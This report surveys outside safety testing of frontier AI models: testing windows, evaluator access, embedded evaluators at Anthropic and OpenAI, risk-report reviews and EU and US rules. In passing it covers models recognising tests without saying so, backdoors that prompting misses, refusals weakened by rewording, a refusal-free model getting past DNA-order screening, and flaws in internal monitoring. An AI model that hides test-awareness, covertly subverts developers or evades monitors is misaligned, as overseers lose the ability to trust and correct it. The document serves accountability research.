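SecureBio's work on two OpenAI models shows how much access to a model without trained refusals can matter. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI switched off the separate biology filters, but the model kept its trained refusals. It refused so often in a protein-design test that SecureBio could conclude little from the remaining answers.

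Two months later, SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* also covered tests of a version without those refusals. One task was to get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version without refusals did better than any model SecureBio had tested, although its method would be inconvenient for a real attacker. The version meant for launch refused the task. If SecureBio had received only the launch version, it could not have told whether the model was unable to do the task or just unwilling.

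Deeper access can partly make up for a short test, since token probabilities give a precise estimate from fewer samples. Extra documents help much less if evaluators don't have time to read them. Finding some faults also requires a particular kind of access. For instance, evaluators who can only prompt the model may miss a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a secret trigger, even if they know exactly what data the developer used.

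### How long evaluators get

Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days for testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a voluntary standard from a group of evaluators, uses the same figure but calls that much time "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". A small update to a familiar model may need less.

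Twenty business days, or four working weeks, would cover UK AISI's automated tests and the manual work that follows a worrying result. But if each took two weeks, no time would remain for full expert testing.

The table lists documented testing windows. miclchen collected most of them from system cards and METR's reports, using Claude for the research and checking only some of the results, so a few details may be wrong. The GPT-5.5 dates come from SecureBio's report, the Opus 5.5 figure from METR, and the Astra figures from NPR, which took them from SecureBio's disclosure. US CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

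| Model | Release | Evaluator | Documented window |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI; three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Access began seven days before launch |
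| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | US CAISI | One week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | US CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | SecureBio | 4 business days, after agreeing on 5 |
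| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

GPT-5's testing came closest to the recommended minimum, with 17 working days from METR's first checkpoint to its preliminary results, inclusive. UK AISI had three days with Opus 4.6, 15% of that minimum. By the standard of Charnock and colleagues, most of these tests were too short to meet even the lowest access level.

The table shows no steady trend, and it mixes evaluators who run very different tests. It also leaves out tests whose length was unpublished or too vague to compare, such as the "a number of weeks" that Google gave outside groups with Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a group that studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. He expects the shortage of time to get worse.

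A short testing window is still useful to an evaluator who has the tests ready. In its eight days with GPT-5.5, SecureBio ran four tests of biological knowledge and two sets of tasks for agents. Three of its experts also spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model, and found that rewording a request could weaken the model's refusals. But SecureBio did not systematically search for jailbreaks, so it could not tell whether a determined user would get past the safeguards. It had even less time with Astra and reduced the scope of its assessment. Short windows especially limit new experiments, which an evaluator may need most when a model behaves in an unfamiliar way.

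### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic gave Apollo Research one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, then released the model on 5 February. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

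Apollo's tests for covert misbehaviour can easily become unreliable if the model knows it is being tested. Apollo had already warned that Claude Sonnet 4.5's deception rate might have been low for this reason. Opus 4.6 could apparently often recognise a test without mentioning it, so a good score on Apollo's existing tests would have been weak evidence that the model was honest.

Apollo was right to decline to give a formal assessment, because publishing one based on tests it did not trust might have led readers to believe that specialists had cleared the model. However, its decision did not stop the release. An outside test can block a release only if the developer treats a missing assessment as a reason to wait, and developers do not usually promise to do so. When an evaluator declines, the people deciding on the release therefore have less evidence but no duty to delay.

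### When the tested version is not the released one

Developers often keep changing a model while outsiders test it. METR tested an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5, and UK AISI had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio received several checkpoints of GPT-5.6 Sol and reported on the one that OpenAI said was representative of the launch version. Evaluators usually have to trust such statements.

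A mismatch between the tested checkpoint and the released model matters most when the test result is reassuring. If a checkpoint fails to break into a test network and the developer then trains it on programming for two more weeks, the released model might succeed. A finding of danger is more likely to remain true, because later safety training often changes only which requests a model will carry out. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such training can leave harmful abilities accessible.

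Findings about safeguards go out of date more easily, since a developer can change a filter without retraining the model. OpenAI switched off its biology filters while SecureBio measured Sol's abilities, so SecureBio had to test the safeguards separately. It did so after Sol's limited release to some trusted organisations in June. Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best systems, and answered 99% of the safe ones.

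Longer testing windows can widen the gap between the model that evaluators test and the one that is released. Charnock and colleagues accept that a model may change so much in 20 business days that the evaluator's version no longer resembles the final one. UK AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier "proxy" model, but nobody has established how similar the proxy would need to be to the final model.

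A reasonable compromise is to do the slower testing on an early checkpoint and repeat a short set of automated tests on the final version. If the scores differ noticeably, the evaluator has reason to look again. Matching scores would make a large change in the tested abilities less likely, but would not prove that the two versions are equally safe.

### Why developers limit access and time

Security is the strongest reason to limit evaluators' access. An outsider could use token probabilities to work out parts of a model's architecture that the developer wants to keep secret. A malicious evaluator could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and a leaked report on a filter's weaknesses would help other attackers. Evaluators who work with several developers might also accidentally pass technical know-how from one to another.

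Charnock and colleagues reply that developers can keep the model on their own servers and let evaluators run only approved operations. Accounts can expire automatically, logs can record what each person did, and evaluators can read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises. UK AISI gives companies and individual tests code names and limits information to named staff. These measures protect the model's weights well but are less effective at protecting knowledge, because an evaluator who learns a jailbreak will still know it after their access ends.

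Developers have sometimes accepted that risk. OpenAI and Anthropic have given the British and American institutes details of their filters and known vulnerabilities so that testers could attack the safeguards more precisely. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 access "clearly within reach" for frontier companies, and this example supports their view.

The case for caution is stronger in hacking tests. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations for several weeks. A small non-profit may not be able to build a sandbox that can contain a model able to escape most others. Running the test in the developer's isolated environment would reduce the risk of escape, but the evaluator would then depend on the developer's equipment and staff.

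Secrecy also limits what developers tell evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving evaluators only the minimum information necessary and protecting training data and model weights. But a developer can easily set that minimum too low. For instance, if an evaluator doesn't know that hidden instructions tell the model to avoid certain biology questions, it may wrongly conclude that the model can't answer them.

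Developers also have practical reasons to keep tests short. Staff have to set up access, answer questions and supervise the work, and a longer test may delay the launch. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each test and using standard terms to shorten negotiations. These measures are a modest burden for a company preparing a frontier model.

The schedule is a weaker excuse, because the developer sets it. Although the final version may be ready only days before launch, the developer usually has earlier checkpoints it could share. Early access is possible even for a major release, since METR had access to GPT-5 four weeks before it came out. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that testing is rushed because the companies "have all the bargaining power". An evaluator who asks for two more weeks can refuse the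 work, as Apollo in effect did, but can't make the developer wait.

### Who pays, who chooses and who publishes

METR does not take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it gets free use of some of their products. It has acknowledged that this and its work on unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment but accepts no funding for other assessments. It discloses the arrangement in its public reports and never lets payment depend on the results. Public money can reduce evaluators' reliance on developers. For example, SecureBio belongs to a group of organisations that won a three-year contract to supply evaluations to the European Commission.

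Letting developers choose their evaluators is probably a bigger problem than letting them pay the evaluators. The developer normally decides whom to invite, when the work starts and how deep it goes. An unpaid evaluator may still worry that it will lose access to the next model if its report is harsh, and the developer can favour evaluators who ask for less time or information. A public body that assigned evaluators to models would weaken both incentives, provided it had enough qualified evaluators to choose from.

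Only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist worldwide, according to Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI companies. Many of their staff know people at the companies they assess. METR has disclosed that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff, and that people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. It has since adopted a policy on conflicts of interest. Robin Bloomfield, a safety specialist who has worked on nuclear power and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have met through work. Disclosure is therefore more realistic than a rule against all personal ties, although it doesn't remove the bias.

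Control over publication varies because the field has no binding rules. A developer can summarise an outside test in its own system card and leave out the conditions that would help readers interpret it. SecureBio guards against this by publishing its own report or statement alongside the developer's when the results are suitable for the public. It chooses its methods, writes its own conclusions, and gives developers no authority to remove unfavourable findings. If it withholds anything, it states whether the omission materially affects its conclusions.

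SecureBio also publishes how long its access lasted and how any shortage of time affected its judgement. Outsiders know how short the Astra test was because SecureBio disclosed it. An evaluator with little power to demand better conditions can still disclose poor ones, which helps readers judge how much weight to give its findings.

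## Evaluators embedded in the company and outside review of its risk reports

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Anthropic pledged to give them the same level of access as its employees, and on 12 September Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same. Evaluators with that access can examine the company as well as its models. For example, they can find out whether monitors covered an entire training run, or whether staff reported a problem that the system card leaves out.

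Outsiders had rarely been given such a broad task. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes third-party assessments as evaluations of frontier models that confirm a safety claim or add evidence for it. Before July 2026, such an evaluation could have shown that OpenAI's models were good at hacking, but it would not have shown that some of the company's test runs had no monitor, a gap that helped the Hugging Face attack go unnoticed.

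### Early visits

METR had begun to examine companies before the pledges. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the danger from misaligned agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. The assessment covered a fixed month and was not tied to a product launch, so it could include models that no customer had used. In another exercise, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*.

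The investigation of the Hugging Face attack showed how much outside reviewers can miss on a short visit. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the work took six days over three visits. The researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

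They also had more material than they could read. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong or lacked key details. A team that stays for months has more time to read the records itself and a better chance of noticing that one is missing.

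### Who controls the findings

Access does little for the public if the company decides what the evaluator may publish. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, both companies privately wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed.

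Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

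The companies' main fear is that evaluators will carry trade secrets to a competitor. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. The fear has some basis, since METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and had later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. But a ban on working at two companies at once would make evaluations harder to staff, because so few people can do this work. It would also make it harder for evaluators to compare companies and see which one is unusually careless.

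Redactions are hard to agree on because a trade secret can also be evidence of risk. For example, a company might want to hide how it rewards a model during training, while an outside reviewer needs those details to judge whether the rewards encourage deception. Reuters saw a contract that can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a contract, whoever decides what is confidential has a lot of control over what the evaluator can publish.

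Evaluators may also hold back when no contract requires it. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their Hugging Face report in response to OpenAI's comments. They stand by their findings, praise the access they eventually got, and say that the published version omits nothing else important to their conclusions. They also say that worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents influenced their drafting and redactions.

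According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, METR and Redwood found several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal monitoring that summer, but they had agreed to publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose OpenAI's redactions.

Evaluators responded with their own terms in a letter published in September, which calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the pioneers of modern AI. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and let evaluators tell readers about redactions and limits on access.

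OpenAI had set out its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for assessment. The first is the safety cases for training, evaluation and deployment. Assessors would ask whether the evidence holds up, whether staff followed the conditions, and whether training rewards deception. For the second, safeguards, they would use grey-box access to test whether the protections withstand jailbreaks.

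The principles also give developers time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. The delay makes sense for a working jailbreak, which attackers could copy, but less sense for a finding that the company skipped a safety review, which nobody could use in an attack.

### METR's placement at Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to its internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that their access is roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks. An employee who doubts a test result can therefore mention it to METR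 during ordinary work.

Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions, but only in narrowly defined categories such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. METR may publicly question a redaction as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. If Anthropic cited model architecture to hide an embarrassing incident, METR could tell readers that the redaction was unjustified and that it affected the conclusions.

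The same categories also limit what METR can see. Without customer data, it cannot read the real conversations in which someone may have misused a model. The exclusion of legally privileged material could matter more, because when a company asks its lawyers to investigate an incident, part of that investigation may become privileged. METR could then lose access to that part when it most needs it.

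Anthropic is developing three tiers of terms for evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can challenge in public. The third tier, the most generous, gives evaluators similar publication rights and employee-like access. METR is so far the only evaluator in it.

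SecureBio is in the first tier, even though it has tested several frontier models. It normally controls its own reports, so needing approval to publish gives it less control than usual. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after its current review. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, is also working with Anthropic, and Hugging Face is in talks.

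A company can reasonably give a new evaluator access gradually, because it needs to learn whether the evaluator can keep secrets. A gradual approach to publication is harder to defend, because Anthropic could protect its secrets by applying the redaction rules it accepts for METR to a new evaluator, without keeping the right to block the whole report.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi notes that OpenAI presented them as part of its commitments under the White House Accord, an agreement between the government and leading AI companies, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

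A team of six from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. OpenAI wants them to assess four claims: that training did not encourage such subversion, that demanding tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while staff were using them, and that the models' reasoning would reveal it. The last claim is a backup in case one of the others is wrong.

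Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the remaining claims. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request them just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what employees tell Apollo, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from a report based on rumour or a misunderstood remark. But if an engineer says that a monitor was off for a weekend, and no surviving record shows it, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then tell readers only that OpenAI had declined and how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

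METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and will sample checkpoints, records of the model's work, and monitoring data. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than the survey of misalignment METR had proposed. It would not cover a model that behaves well throughout the run but badly once staff connect it to the company's code. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed on a wider assessment of monitoring but have not yet settled its scope.

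Transluce will spend six weeks examining the quality and coverage of the alignment evaluations that OpenAI runs in post-training. It may not publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use, although outsiders know least about those models.

**Goodfire** specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor training runs and correct unwanted behaviour. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, though it also plans to publish some of what it learns. thezvi compares this to contract work, which seems fair. Goodfire may well make a model safer, but it will act more like an outside specialist on the development team than an independent reviewer.

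The table compares these agreements with Anthropic's arrangements for METR and SecureBio.

| Assessor | Question | Access | Duration | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Are the company's models, safety practices and risk management sound? | Close to that of Anthropic's risk teams, without customer data, privileged material or model architecture | Not specified | No approval needed; redactions in named categories, which METR can question publicly |
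| SecureBio at Anthropic | Is the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report sound? | Narrow, first tier | One review | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Could models covertly subvert their developers, and would OpenAI notice? | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems and approved staff | Four months | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
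| METR at OpenAI | How did the model misbehave in the largest reinforcement learning run? | Samples of checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring data from that run | Not specified | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good are the post-training alignment evaluations? | Selected models, evaluations, results, safety case documents and approved staff | Six weeks, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | After redaction; no results on models that only staff use |
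| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training, and how can OpenAI correct it? | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Not specified | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings made public |

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Critics soon pointed out that none of these assessors has the same access as an OpenAI employee. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that none of the four has access to the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. Slack matters because people often mention a problem to colleagues long before they put it in a report. Von Arx says interviews help evaluators find their blind spots.

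OpenAI also approves which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An unapproved employee therefore couldn't discuss a complaint about the company's safety work in any depth without the company knowing first. Mother Jones adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of technical difficulty, security risks or intellectual property.

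OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside safety collaboration. thezvi warns that the firings, justified or not, may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators.

All three regard the new agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators, calls the pledge "an awkward overpromise". Mikita Balesni recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. They are in dispute with their former employer, but the published terms support their main point.

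According to thezvi, none of the assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Yet in its September principles, OpenAI had asked assessors to check whether staff kept to the conditions of a safety case. Transluce will see some safety case documents, but its task is to assess the evaluations.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

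That reply is partly fair. The assessors will see training data, unreleased checkpoints and monitoring records that evaluators have rarely seen, and thezvi welcomes the choice of partners. But the lack of an industry standard does not explain why OpenAI fell short of a standard its own chief executive had set. Anthropic had also shown a month earlier that a frontier developer could offer one evaluator much more access. Unlike an employee, OpenAI's assessors mostly cannot follow a suspicion from a Slack message to the code and then to the person who wrote it.

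### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's placement to regulators stationing permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Both arrangements let people watch decisions develop and follow up on a problem months later, which a visitor with a week's access cannot do.

METR's team may be too small for the work. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures developed over decades. He expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents while also trying to design their own tests. In his experience of security audits, a small team finds real faults in the areas it reaches and leaves others unexamined. METR has raised commitments of around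 $71 million, so it can probably afford to send more people if Anthropic lets them in.

The more important difference is that METR has no legal power over Anthropic. Bank examiners work for a regulator that can order the bank to change its practices, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Anthropic, by contrast, chose METR. If METR found that a model needed stronger monitoring, it could persuade Anthropic's staff or publish the finding, but it could not make the company add the monitoring.

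METR can tell the public what it found, which is an advantage over American bank regulators, who generally keep examination results confidential. Publication is METR's main source of influence, so the dispute over redactions matters more for an AI evaluator than it would for a bank examiner with legal powers.

### Outside review of risk reports

Outsiders can also check a developer's written argument that its models are acceptably safe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts, so METR could see what the public version left out.

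An outside review can find a weak argument even when every fact in it is correct. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, its coarse questions and how they were framed, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

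Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires a full outside review of a risk report only if the report is "significantly redacted" and covers a model that Anthropic has found to cross the threshold for automated AI research. A report is significantly redacted if its public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully decide whether to agree with it. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each make that judgement.

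The first condition is a weakness because it makes outside review compulsory only after Anthropic itself concludes that a model has crossed the research threshold, and that conclusion is one of the things an outsider most needs to check. If a flawed survey led the company to place a model below the threshold, the same mistake would remove the requirement for outside review. Anthropic had made no such finding, so METR's reviews went beyond what the policy required, unless the Trust had requested them.

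Anthropic chooses the reviewer, but it must consult the board and obtain the Trust's approval. The reviewer needs experience with dangerous-capability evaluations and should not depend entirely on Anthropic or similar companies for its revenue and reputation. Neither the organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy also excludes reviewers with family, romantic or household ties to Anthropic's staff. This is a strict rule for a field in which METR has had to disclose its own close personal relationships.

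The outside reviewer receives the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. Those comments should cover the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, ways to reduce the risk, and whether the redactions hide anything important to a disagreement. Anthropic does not restrict what the reviewer may publish, apart from confidential information.

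SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the chemical and biological risks in an earlier report. The review discussed what an outsider would need to draw public conclusions about the risk, including all the non-public data behind Anthropic's judgement and answers to follow-up questions. This access matters for Anthropic's CB-2 findings because they depend heavily on experts' opinions of how feasible the model's plans were. An outsider who sees only the average score cannot tell whether the experts agreed or whether one of them was seriously worried.

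SecureBio is now reviewing the corresponding chapter of the August report. That chapter also concerns Anthropic's conduct, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates. The filters were off for eleven months, and a test of the public model, with its filters on, would not have revealed this.

### Which arrangements can affect a release

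None of these outsiders has a vote on a release, so their influence depends on when they find something and whom they can tell. METR's team at Anthropic is in the best position because it can see evidence about a model before launch, raise a concern with the people preparing it, and publish without permission if they ignore it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can still go ahead with a release, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2 soon after METR's estimate of research acceleration.

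At OpenAI, Goodfire could change a particular model most directly, because its researchers help debug training runs while there is still time to alter the result. The public might never learn what Goodfire found. METR's assessment of the largest reinforcement learning run could also affect the resulting model, if METR reports before OpenAI releases that model.

Apollo and Transluce are more likely to influence later models. If Apollo began when OpenAI announced the agreement, its four months of work would end in mid-March 2027, and OpenAI could release several models in the meantime. Apollo might still warn OpenAI about a checkpoint during that time. Transluce's findings could improve the tests OpenAI uses on its next models. In its planned second assessment, Transluce would also learn how evaluation results inform release decisions.

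Reviews of risk reports have mostly come too late to inform the release of the models they cover. METR (2026) published its review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March, five weeks after Anthropic released the model. METR examined two versions of the report and expected Anthropic to revise the public version to match the second. Review can therefore still improve what the public knows about a model after its release. METR's May review applied only to Opus 4.6 and less capable models, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the May review therefore did not cover Claude Mythos Preview.

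The delay was longer for the August report, which covered the period to 15 July. METR's reviews of the misalignment and automated research sections came out 67 and 83 days after the report. In the meantime, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A reviewer's objection can still shape the next risk report or lead the company to tighten safeguards on a model that customers already use.

Anthropic could make these reviews more timely without giving outsiders a veto. Under its policy, it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report, and it may later require this. Directors would then read the objections while they could still act on them. A review could also affect a launch if it covered the new model and finished before its release, but Anthropic's policy does not tie risk reports to releases.

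## What laws and government agreements require before release

Outside evaluators cannot stop a release, and none of the main laws or agreements in the European Union and the United States requires a developer to get a public body's approval before releasing a frontier model. The laws mostly require developers to assess their models, hand over or publish the results, and report serious incidents. The European Commission has the strongest powers because it can have a model taken off the market.

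### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm, if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level, or of learning that it will. Officials may therefore hear about a model months before its launch. The developer must also evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

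A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Developers do not have to sign it, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may show compliance with the Act in other ways. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, so it has to show the Commission that it complies in another way.

A company that signs the Code must write a Safety and Security Model Report before it puts a model on the European market. The report sets out the risks, the tests, the safeguards and the developer's reasons for finding the remaining risk acceptable. It goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The full report can arrive up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version first and the Office believes the developer is acting in good faith. The Code doesn't require the developer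 to wait for a reply, so a company could release the model the day after submitting its report.

The Code is stricter about outside testing. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) notes that companies must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, with two exceptions:

- **The model is similarly safe.** The developer can show that it is at least as safe as a model that has already gone through the Code's process.
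- **No evaluator is available.** The developer has made reasonable efforts to find a qualified one and failed.

The first exception avoids repeating a long assessment for every small update. But the developer makes the comparison itself, partly from benchmark scores, and when benchmarks are saturated, a more dangerous model can score about the same as the old one. The second exception, for developers that can't find an evaluator, could matter more than it seems to, because only a few dozen evaluation organisations exist. Fewer of them will be willing to work with a developer that offers only four days of access, starting a week before launch. Under the Code, companies are therefore expected to start looking early.

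Evaluators should get "adequate access", which can include the model's internal activity, its token probabilities, its step-by-step reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. As written, this is close to white-box access, which no outside evaluator had used on a closed model by January 2026. Few documented assessments have lasted the 20 business days that the Code recommends for most tests.

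The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, get access to a model and have it recalled. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials might try to use these powers before a launch if a model report worried them, but they would have only days to read the report, test the model and justify a restriction, so the Commission is much more likely to act against a model that is already on sale.

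### State laws in the United States

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before or when they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a transparency report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risk. The report must state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, but the law does not require developers to use any.

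SB 53 also covers some risks that arise before release. About every three months, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of their models. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a materially false statement about whether the company follows its framework. A precise promise is therefore riskier for a company than a vague one. For example, a single unmonitored run could be evidence of a violation if the framework says that staff monitor every test, but a framework that says only that staff may monitor tests would be hard to break.

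New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original text would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor brought the law close to California's. It now mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report incidents. They must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

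California added laws on auditing in September 2026, and Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. Auditors can find that a company skipped its own procedures, which the company might leave out of its transparency report. But annual audits aren't timed to model releases, so if auditors finish in January and the company releases a model in February, the next audit could come eleven months after the release.

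These state laws may not last in their present form. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026).

### How OpenAI fits the rules to its own process

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The governance framework applies parts of the company's Preparedness Framework to particular legal duties. OpenAI (2026) still treats the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its safety work, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

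OpenAI uses the same documents to meet requirements in California and the EU. Its governance framework is both the safety framework that California requires and the public summary of the framework that the European Code requires. A single report on each model counts as the transparency report in California and the model report in Europe. OpenAI OpCo is responsible for compliance in the United States, and OpenAI Ireland in the EU.

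OpenAI sorts models into three risk tiers each for hacking, weapons and loss of control. The top hacking tier is nearly the same as the Critical level in the Preparedness Framework. If the residual risk is above the level OpenAI judges acceptable, OpenAI will not release the model until it has added safeguards.

The framework is less definite than the Code in two places. OpenAI says it "may solicit" help from outside experts, whereas the Code requires independent evaluators unless an exception applies. OpenAI could still comply by bringing in evaluators for every model that needs them, but the framework makes no commitment that the public could check. The Code also requires developers to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may handle it better than testing before release. That is plausible for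 an influence campaign, which depends on real accounts and audiences, but it leaves little evidence about manipulation for a release decision.

OpenAI will update a model's report if something seriously undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, such as further training or a serious incident. It also checks every six months whether its most capable models need a new report. It can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. OpenAI releases models so often that it could skip updates regularly, although customers may keep using the older model for a long time.

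### Voluntary tests and agreements

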